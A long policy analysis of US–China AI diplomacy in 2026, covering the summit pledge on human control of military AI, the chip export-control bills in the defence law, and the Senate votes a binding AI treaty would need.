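On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a New York group that promotes contact between the two countries, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He said the Shenzhen meeting the following week would advance the dialogue, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow the development of AI.

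Before the meeting, Nvidia's chief executive abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and on Monday 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Trump and Xi still met for an hour on the 19th, and Bessent said later that the spying allegations had not come up. Ng quotes George Chen, a consultant in Shenzhen, who thought the two governments might prefer to start with farm trade because results were easier to show there than on AI or chips.

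The presidents repeated their September positions on AI. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, and Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a summary on a financial news site, reported that the two had agreed to establish minimum guardrails but did not specify them.

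Bessent described the only specific result on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he gave two versions in the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing which of two trucks to hit, while the second might cover only the order to start a war. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

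On either reading, the promise restricts the two armed forces less than it seems to. American policy already requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and does not forbid autonomous weapons. China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon an operator could switch off would not count. Each government could keep the promise and still build the weapons it had already planned.

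It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still due. On the 24th, five days after Trump and Xi had met, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), a column for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described the next session as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials, or any result from one, by early December, though officials may have met in private. The White House could argue that the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange it had promised "by November". That argument is harder to make under the Chinese text, because specialists were supposed to have worked on definitions and reporting rules, and no such work has been made public.

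Abiri suggested that the governments use their next session, whenever it takes place, to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go beyond comparing tests to discussing duties for companies, which Trump has resisted at home.

Congressional critics of China were working on other matters that week. The House Select Committee on China published its report on Chinese open-weight models the day after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent responded to hawkish opinion in general by treating safety and rivalry as separate subjects, saying that the promise on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

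### Fears in Taiwan and Japan

Governments in Taipei and Tokyo have long had reason to worry when an American president gets on well with a Chinese leader. In July 1971, Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, a trip his administration had prepared in secret. Japan's prime minister learned of the plan only minutes before the announcement. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations that October. In 1982, the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to the island, and Taiwan's supporters in Congress still quote this assurance whenever a summit approaches.

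Trump has given them new reasons. Before meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he announced that "the G2" would be convening, a term that suggests two powers settling matters for everyone else. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had advised Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, which her government denied. Trump and Xi also held a summit with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons, according to the Straits Times. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for protection.

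Those episodes concerned security and Taiwan's status, and AI played little part in them. An AI deal could still affect Taiwan and Japan directly. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, and Japan is a leading supplier of the machines and materials they need. In 2023 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment after pressure from Washington. If the United States later relaxed its own chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, it would be trading away leverage that had cost Japanese companies sales.

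The Shenzhen promise also raises a military problem. American commanders have publicly discussed using swarms of drones to slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China would try to jam the links between those drones and their operators, so the drones would be most useful if they could keep fighting without instructions. The promise would rule that out if "any military decisions" were read strictly, but not if it were read loosely. Taiwan, which was not represented at the meeting, has a large stake in which reading the two governments choose.

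Allies could also miss a warning because the incident channel runs only between the United States and China. If a Chinese model began attacking Japanese banks, Japan would depend on China to warn the United States and on the United States to relay the warning. The United States could address this without China's consent by promising to send its allies every alert, or at least those that concern them.

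The allies' worst fears have not come true so far. The announced results on AI contain no concession on chips or Taiwan, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. No public evidence shows that Taipei or Tokyo delayed or changed a step in the AI talks. Some members of Congress who would support a simple exchange of safety warnings share the allies' worry, so it matters more as a limit on what Washington and Beijing can agree to next.

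### Why September produced no binding agreement

Neither government is known to have proposed a binding text in September. The two sides were preparing a channel and a schedule, and they got both. The lack of a stronger agreement needs explaining mainly because so many people had called for one. Of the four explanations proposed, Trump's own views are the best-supported reason for the lack of binding limits. Lack of preparation explains why even the modest results were so vague.

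Fear of criticism from hawks at home may have given Trump a reason to keep an AI deal small, but it did not restrain him elsewhere. Bessent's November speech, which warned about illusions, and the chip restrictions that came just before Shenzhen both fit this explanation. Yet Trump was remarkably warm towards Xi in public, and at the same summit he agreed to tariff cuts, a longer truce and a military memorandum. People who object in principle to deals with Beijing would dislike all of these, so if they were strong enough to stop an AI agreement, it is odd that they did not stop the others.

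Trump also had political cover for going further, since the Democrats who might have accused him of weakness were among those asking for an agreement. No official has said, on the record or in a known leak, that the administration dropped or weakened an AI proposal because of objections in Congress. The objections may still have had an effect, since officials often discard an idea that they expect to cause trouble before they write it down. But what is publicly known is not enough to show that objectors decided the result.

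**Trump's dislike of regulation.** The evidence for this comes from Trump himself, who made the decision. He said in May that guardrails were hard to combine with competition, in September that he would leave regulation where it was, and in November that he opposed global rules. He made the November statement after the midterm elections, in which his party lost heavily, so he was not just trying to help Republicans win. He has taken much the same position on rules for American companies, which involve no agreement with China.

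Trump's reasons do overlap with those of the defence hawks. Like senators such as Jim Banks, he argues that limits would make the United States lose its lead. He may have taken the argument from them, but it is just as possible that he holds it for his own reasons or heard it from technology executives who want fewer rules. No public evidence shows which. The argument can prevail in the White House even if the people who make it in Congress have no influence there. Trump is also less consistent than this account suggests. In May he said both that guardrails did not really work between competitors and that he wanted some. He might therefore accept a limit that, like the Shenzhen promise, seemed to require no sacrifice.

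Many Chinese strategists distrust arms control, and at Geneva China's delegation treated chip controls as part of any honest discussion of AI. Such suspicion would lead Beijing to refuse inspections, or any limits that kept it in second place. In September, however, China publicly asked for more cooperation than the United States would give. Xi called for human control, his spokesmen repeatedly said that China was ready to carry out what the leaders had agreed, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted firm requirements to report incidents.

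Beijing risked very little by making such appeals while Trump was certain to turn them down, and they made China look like the responsible party. A better test of Beijing's willingness to agree would be a US request for a painful concession, such as a limit on publishing the weights of powerful models. There is no sign that Washington has made such a request. Chinese suspicion could therefore be a serious obstacle to a future agreement even if it did little to shape this one.

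**Lack of preparation.** The two governments agreed in May to start talking but held their first session only days before the summit. A Chinese source involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very tight, and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Such a source has a motive to blame the schedule, because that offends nobody, but the timetable supports the claim. The September text supports it too. It is thin and doesn't define "incident", which officials who had spent the summer on the subject could presumably have done.

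More time alone would probably not have produced binding limits. The governments had almost two more months before Shenzhen and still published no rules for the channel. The shortage of time was also partly a choice. Trump and Xi both had officials who could have met in June, and their trade negotiators settled details as specific as coal tonnages. An administration that badly wanted an AI agreement would have started earlier, so the late start partly reflected what the president wanted.

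Some people outside the two national governments have suggested ways to avoid the obstacle. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that progress in Washington might be slow, and that California could go first in building trust and a framework with China. California has signed non-binding climate memoranda with Chinese ministries and provinces before, and many of the leading AI companies are based there. But to be effective, the plan would need a binding agreement, which the US Constitution bars states from making with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, where the objectors would have a vote.

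## Bills in Congress to keep chip controls out of any bargain

Most American export controls on chips are Commerce Department rules, so a president can relax them without asking Congress. By December 2026 the House's final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, included three bills that would take away part of that power. Their supporters include determined opponents of Beijing and senators who are open to AI talks but don't want chips to be part of the negotiations.

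### What the administration has already traded

Supporters of the bills worry that a president will relax the controls in return for promises. On 23 September 2026, while Xi was in Washington, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). At the same news conference, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Congress should set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks with China in which technology executives took part.

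The best evidence for Schumer's charge is that in 2025 Trump agreed to suspend a US export control in exchange for China suspending its own. That September, the Commerce Department had extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned by half or more. China responded in October with sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its new rules for a year.

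In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the chip at the centre of the argument, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026 and granted licences in May, the month of the Beijing summit. Nvidia says the licences have attracted little interest. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

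Washington received no promise about AI in either case. It got relief from the rare-earth controls in the first and hoped for money in the second. The results announced at the two autumn summits of 2026 contain no concession on chips. The sponsors are therefore extrapolating from how Trump has bargained over other things, which is reasonable because the same officials negotiate with China over tariffs, chips and AI.

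The White House rejects the charge. Its spokesman Kush Desai said that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad, and that Trump's export controls were the strictest in modern history. Biden did let Nvidia sell some chips in China, but only those below a performance limit set by his officials, who said before the Geneva talks that the limit was not negotiable.

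### The three bills in the defence law

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict a president most directly. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads it in the Senate. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the House version, which his committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026. The act would bar sales to China and other "countries of concern" of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington could keep licensing case by case.

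The act would also give Congress a say over chip exports. Mast modelled his version on the law for arms sales, under which the administration notifies Congress of a planned sale and Congress has a fixed period to pass a resolution blocking it. The president can veto the resolution. Trump did so three times in 2019 over arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. In the early 1990s, the first President Bush likewise vetoed the conditions Congress tried to put on China's trade status.

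So the firm part of the act is a temporary ban. If the ban took effect at the end of 2026, its minimum period would run out in mid-2028, while Trump was still in office. He could then license Blackwell sales unless Congress extended the ban or blocked him with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would require a way to track the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with one. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March 2026.

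The House version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, according to the committee's text as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The department could choose a signal that reveals roughly where a chip is, or just "periodic on-site audits" at the buyer's premises, so the bill is looser than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be unannounced, because a smuggler who knows the date can return the chips before the inspectors arrive. This is a sound criticism of audits, but the department could avoid the problem by choosing another mechanism.

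The third bill, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it in April 2026 with Schumer, the Idaho Republican Jim Risch and the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment.

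The version in the NDAA is milder. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours "maximum pressure" on China, told Reuters that negotiators had softened it, but that it would still require a ban on using American technology in several important tools that companies can now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK, from the new equipment controls, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

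McGuire added that the NDAA would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would put into law a restriction on Chinese firms renting computing power abroad, a practice the department had begun to address through a rule in November.

### How the bills got into the final text

Supporters had tried the same route in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate included the act in its version of the NDAA. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House backing, and negotiators took the act out of the final bill.

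The 2026 bills started in much the same way. In July Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's NDAA (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), and Republican leaders agreed to include the other two. The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills the last approval they needed. That day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November and since returned.

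Senators asked Huang whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. They also asked about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials allege that she has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. According to The Business Times, the new criticism of Huang and Nvidia pushed lawmakers to back the package.

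The House text appeared on 8 December and runs to more than 4,000 pages. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. Trump can't strike out the chip provisions and sign the rest. He vetoed that year's NDAA in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The second attempt got further in 2026 after the scandal weakened Nvidia, the opponent that had won the year before, and Democrats found they could use the controls to attack Trump. Distrust of Beijing doesn't explain the difference, because people who distrust it wanted these measures just as much in 2025. The bills also have public support, with a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute finding 57 per cent of Americans in favour of strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent against, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US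 must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks told an audience that the figure was "over 60 per cent", but he seems to have meant a broader question about whether semiconductor trade policy should put military advantage ahead of sales.

### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to cut far more ties with China. In January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success set off the fall in Nvidia's shares, he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China and American investment in Chinese AI. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies.

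The chip bills leave Americans free to work with Chinese researchers on other things. Hawley's bill would prohibit an American university from working with a Chinese partner whether the project aimed to build a better model or to study how models deceive their users. American and Chinese diplomats could still meet, but American companies could hardly compare safety tests with a laboratory in Shanghai. The bill comes close to writing a principled objection into law, because it makes no exception for cooperation that would benefit the United States.

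Hawley introduced it without a co-sponsor, and it is not in the NDAA. The NDAA's own research provision is far narrower. The contents list of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an extension of existing limits on defence money for basic research with "certain academic institutions". Congress has been much more willing to control what China can buy than to ban contact.

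Some members want restrictions that go beyond chips. In July Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of additional Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. In November John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected to reported talks about Microsoft selling AI cloud services to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and giving it access to OpenAI's models. He said in a statement on the committee's website that American companies should not be "playing both sides" of the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

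### Who opposes the chip bills

The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, but its position on the 2026 package is less clear. In January David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, publicly sided with critics of Mast's bill. In September Desai defended the administration's record without mentioning the bills. Trump has a clear interest in keeping his discretion, but he has had less reason to fight for Nvidia since its chief executive became a liability.

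Technology companies have opposed the bills openly. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of trade associations that wrote to congressional leaders on 3 September. They argued that Cotton's bill would "directly undermine American diplomatic engagement" by making foreigners distrust American products. They meant efforts to persuade other countries to buy American technology, not talks with Beijing.

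In July 2025, after members of Congress called for chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, contained a tracking device or a "backdoor". Nvidia said it did not. A law requiring tracking would make such a denial harder. China's suspicion would also make it harder to use tracking to verify an AI agreement.

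Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, did not join the industry campaign, according to Roll Call. It buys chips rather than selling them, so it loses no sales when Nvidia is shut out of the Chinese market.

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, and the Netherlands restricted some older ones in 2023. The bill would cover more of the older machines. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the bill, as introduced, would also stop ASML from servicing those it has already sold. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025.

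The Dutch object mainly to Washington making the decision for them. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". Dutch legislators wrote to Congress in early December, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had made a similar point in October, saying that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, also announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reported on 7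 December that Sjoerdsma was making a last-minute trip to Washington.

The Chinese embassy condemned all three bills in July. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, said Beijing "firmly" rejected the insertion of negative content about China into the NDAA and told Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He did not say the bills would end talks on AI.

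### What a fixed control does to a negotiation

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions. If Beijing knows that Trump cannot offer Blackwell chips, it gains nothing by holding out for them and may settle for less. The political scientist Robert Putnam wrote in 1988 that the fewer deals a legislature will accept, the better the terms its negotiator can demand, but the greater the risk that no deal is acceptable to both sides.

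The Trade Act of 1974, the law behind China's yearly trade reviews, shows that risk. The Soviet Union had signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1972 and expected normal tariffs, but Congress made them conditional on free emigration, chiefly for Soviet Jews. In January 1975 Moscow repudiated the agreement, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Congress had also angered Moscow by capping its export credits, so the emigration condition was not the only cause. Jewish emigration rose to about 51,000 in 1979, although the condition was still law.

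Sanctions on Iran had a better result. In December 2011 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to add sanctions on Iran's central bank to that year's defence bill, over the Obama administration's objections. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half within two years, partly because the European Union also stopped buying. Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in 2013 and longer ones in 2015. Congress had let the president waive the sanctions, so Obama could offer relief in return. If the chip law lets the president waive the ban in return for a verified agreement, it could strengthen his bargaining position in the same way. Without a waiver, he would have to ask Congress to change the law first, and Beijing might doubt that he could get it changed.

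Evidence from the AI talks is thin. Two months after the embassy denounced the bills, China opened the AI dialogue with Washington. In November it made the promise on military AI even though Washington had just tightened its chip rules. Controls evidently don't stop Beijing from making promises that require little of it. Nobody has tested whether China would accept a more demanding one, such as a limit on publishing powerful models, without relief on chips. Its complaints at Geneva suggest it would ask for this relief.

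Under the bills, a president could still offer China more H200 licences, but the chip has sold poorly and Chinese buyers have shown little interest in them. He could also take companies off the blacklist or promise not to tighten the rules further. Blackwell chips would probably tempt Beijing more, but the AI Overwatch Act would withhold them. The ban would therefore probably remove a valuable concession from talks on an ambitious agreement. It would matter much less to an incident channel, since neither side has tried to trade chips for one.

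Writing chip controls into law would also make a trade crisis harder to end. In 2025 Trump suspended the blacklist rule on his own authority, and China lifted its rare-earth restrictions in exchange. If China retaliated against the new law in the same way, he could not suspend it unless the law allowed him to. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, so a breakdown in those talks could interrupt it even if the two sides did not disagree about AI safety.

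Beijing would at least value a concession more if Congress had approved it. Obama lifted the sanctions on Iran largely through waivers, and Trump reimposed them in 2018 without a vote. That gives China reason to doubt any relief on chips that depends on one president's signature.

The bills might make a modest AI agreement easier to pass. Kim, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, told reporters in May that he was open to AI talks with China. If the law already barred the sale of the best chips, senators like him could support a safety agreement with less fear that it concealed a concession on chips. Cotton and Moolenaar would have one fewer objection, but their complaints about Chinese models and the Communist Party would remain.

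## What a binding AI agreement with China would face in Congress

The chip bills would restrict what a president can offer China. Congress would also have a large say in whether the United States could carry out a binding AI agreement. The number of votes needed would depend on the agreement's legal form, and lawmakers' support would depend on what it required.

### What two proposals would require

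On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal AI agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted common rules for developing, testing and using advanced models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to check that both sides complied. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. Trump had just rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

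The senators did not say how long a pause should last, which models it should cover or who would inspect them. Even their milder request, for testing, would probably need a new law. American companies let the government test advanced models voluntarily, and if a binding agreement required testing, Washington would have to make it compulsory. A pause would mean ordering private companies to stop work. The Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' press release quotes the letter on testing and verification but not on the pause, which is much harder to defend.

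House Democrats had asked for less five days earlier. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera, Sara Jacobs and 26 colleagues wrote to the secretaries of state and the Treasury (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). They wanted a crisis channel, contact between researchers, action against the spread of dangerous AI to third parties, and a sustained dialogue aimed at shared "red lines". None of this had to be binding. The administration announced a dialogue and an incident channel within days, though Bessent was already working on both.

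The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They think building it with present methods could kill everyone, so their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States would have to:

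- ban the training of any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model;
- let Chinese inspectors into American facilities, where any training run above 10²² calculations would need their written approval as well as that of American inspectors;
- register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and keep it at a monitored site;
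- punish research that could lead to superintelligence, and let Chinese officials take part in interviewing American researchers.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that limit because a cluster that size would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so someone with a few unregistered chips could not easily break the ban. Companies could keep running the models they already had.

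Some clauses would trouble even senators who have no particular quarrel with China. A council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as its first members. The two could amend the treaty by mutual agreement, whereas the Senate normally expects to consent to amendments. Either country could, as a last resort, use force to stop a dangerous project, including by attacking a data centre, and the other would promise not to retaliate if the action was justified and proportionate. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to disable its large chip clusters or place them under council-approved control.

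People who expect China to cheat would find a more serious weakness in the inspection rules. Surprise inspections of suspicious sites would need every council member's consent, so Beijing could veto any in China. Scher and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to make up for this. They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead and that neither government has the political will to sign it. They suggest starting with modest measures to build trust.

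### Sixty-seven votes for a treaty

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators taking part, which is 67 if all 100 do, so 34 senators can block it. Hanson (2026) reports in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027, counting two senators who caucus with them. If all 56 voted yes, a treaty would also need 11 of the 44 Republicans. In the Senate elected in 2024, where Democrats had 47 seats, it would have needed 20 Republicans.

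A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a Republican who was afraid to vote yes could still help by staying away. If 16 Republicans were absent and the other 84 senators voted, the treaty would need 56 votes instead of 67. Their absence would have the same effect as 11 more votes in favour.

Senators who object in principle raise the share of the remaining votes that a treaty needs. If 20 senators would reject any text, a treaty needs 67 of the other 80, or 84 per cent. If 30 would, it needs 67 of 70, and a negotiator has to satisfy nearly every senator whose objections depend on the terms, including those who want opposite things. If 34 would, the treaty fails whatever its terms. No senator has had to vote on a binding AI agreement with China, so any figure for how many would reject every text is a guess.

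A treaty can also fail without a vote. The Foreign Relations Committee has to send it to the full Senate, and the majority leader has to find time for it. Democrats will hold the committee chair and the majority leader's post from January. Scher and colleagues' treaty would also need an act of Congress, because the government could not jail researchers or close data centres under the treaty alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed such a law too. The Senate consented to the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that put it into effect at home until October 1998.

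### Three arms control treaties

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Critics said that it left Moscow with too many heavy missiles and that the United States could not fully check compliance. In November the Foreign Relations Committee backed it by nine votes to six, less than the two-thirds share it would need in the full Senate. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty.

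Critics had already put SALT II in danger, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made it impossible to pass in the Senate. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's main limits. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, mostly kept to those limits until 1986. An AI agreement that the Senate never approved could survive in the same way for as long as both governments found it useful.

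The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Bill Clinton had submitted it in 1997, and Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it there for two years. Democrats demanded a debate, and in the autumn of 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, gave them one with less than two weeks to prepare. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few conservatives refused. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against.

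Most opponents gave conditional reasons. They doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, or that American laboratories could vouch for old weapons without testing them. The vote was scheduled so suddenly that Clinton had no chance to answer these doubts, and the small group that refused a delay had far more influence than its size would suggest. Helms had also held up the treaty for two years, a power that a vote count would not have revealed.

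Barack Obama had more success in 2010 with New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The Senate approved it 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. To win votes, Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

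The equivalent for AI might be money for American data centres and defences against hacking. Conditional objectors could accept such a trade, as enough of them did in 2010. This trade would fit a testing agreement better than Scher and colleagues' treaty, which would stop new data centres from training new models and so make them less valuable to a senator who wants the United States to build faster.

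All three treaties were either with Moscow or global. The United States has never concluded a bilateral arms control treaty with China, so a negotiator could not cite China's past compliance with one.

### Sixty votes for an ordinary law

Congress could instead approve an AI agreement by passing a law. The House would need a simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members voted. A simple majority is also enough in the Senate, but it usually takes 60 senators to end debate and reach a vote. With 56 Democrats in favour, the bill would need four Republican senators, rather than the 11 a treaty would need. The president would also have to sign the bill, which he would probably do if he had negotiated the agreement.

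Presidents have submitted arms control agreements for approval by both houses instead of as treaties. In 1972 Richard Nixon used both methods for agreements with Moscow. He submitted limits on missile defences as a treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles for approval by both houses, and both passed easily. The 1961 law on arms limits allows either method. Some senators would still object to losing the two-thirds Senate vote required for treaties, and opponents of the agreement would have the most reason to object.

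Congress can also set the approval procedure in advance. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain civilian nuclear trade agreements take effect unless Congress votes to stop them. The United States signed one with China in 1985. Congress let it through but barred exports under it until the president certified that China was meeting conditions on nuclear proliferation. China was then helping Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the Tiananmen killings later led to further sanctions. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, after China had promised to stop helping unsafeguarded nuclear facilities and to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The objections were conditional and China eventually met most of them, but certification came more than 12 years after the agreement was signed.

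Trump has won Democratic votes for an agreement before. In 2019 Democrats controlled the House and refused to approve his new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada until negotiators strengthened its labour rules. The House then passed it by 385 to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. A special trade law protected that bill from a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to block a vote. No such law covers AI agreements, and passing one would take 60 votes in the Senate.

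### An executive agreement and the Iran precedent

Trump could conclude an executive agreement on his own authority without a vote in Congress. That might be enough for reporting duties on the incident channel, but he could not use that authority to impose a compulsory pause on private companies. Congress could also refuse to fund inspectors or technical staff, as it already restricts funding for space cooperation with China through a budget rider. A later president could also withdraw from the agreement.

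Before Trump's May visit to Beijing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who did not run for another term in 2026, said he supported the trip but wanted something binding that both sides could enforce. He noted that Xi knew Trump would leave office in January 2029, and said any deal was "only as good as" the days left in the administration, according to a Brookings transcript (2026). He was talking about summit deals in general, not about AI.

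A treaty would solve only part of the problem, because presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan when he recognised Beijing, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A treaty is safer mainly because a third of the Senate cannot claim it had no chance to object, and because senators who voted for it have some reason to defend it.

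The Iran deal had no such defenders in the other party. In March 2015, while Obama's officials were still negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, 47 of the 54 Republican senators signed an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Tom Cotton, who was two months into his first term. The senators wrote that without a vote in Congress any deal would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Cotton had already said publicly that he wanted Congress to end the negotiations. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, did not sign, because he was working with Democrats on a law that would let Congress review the deal.

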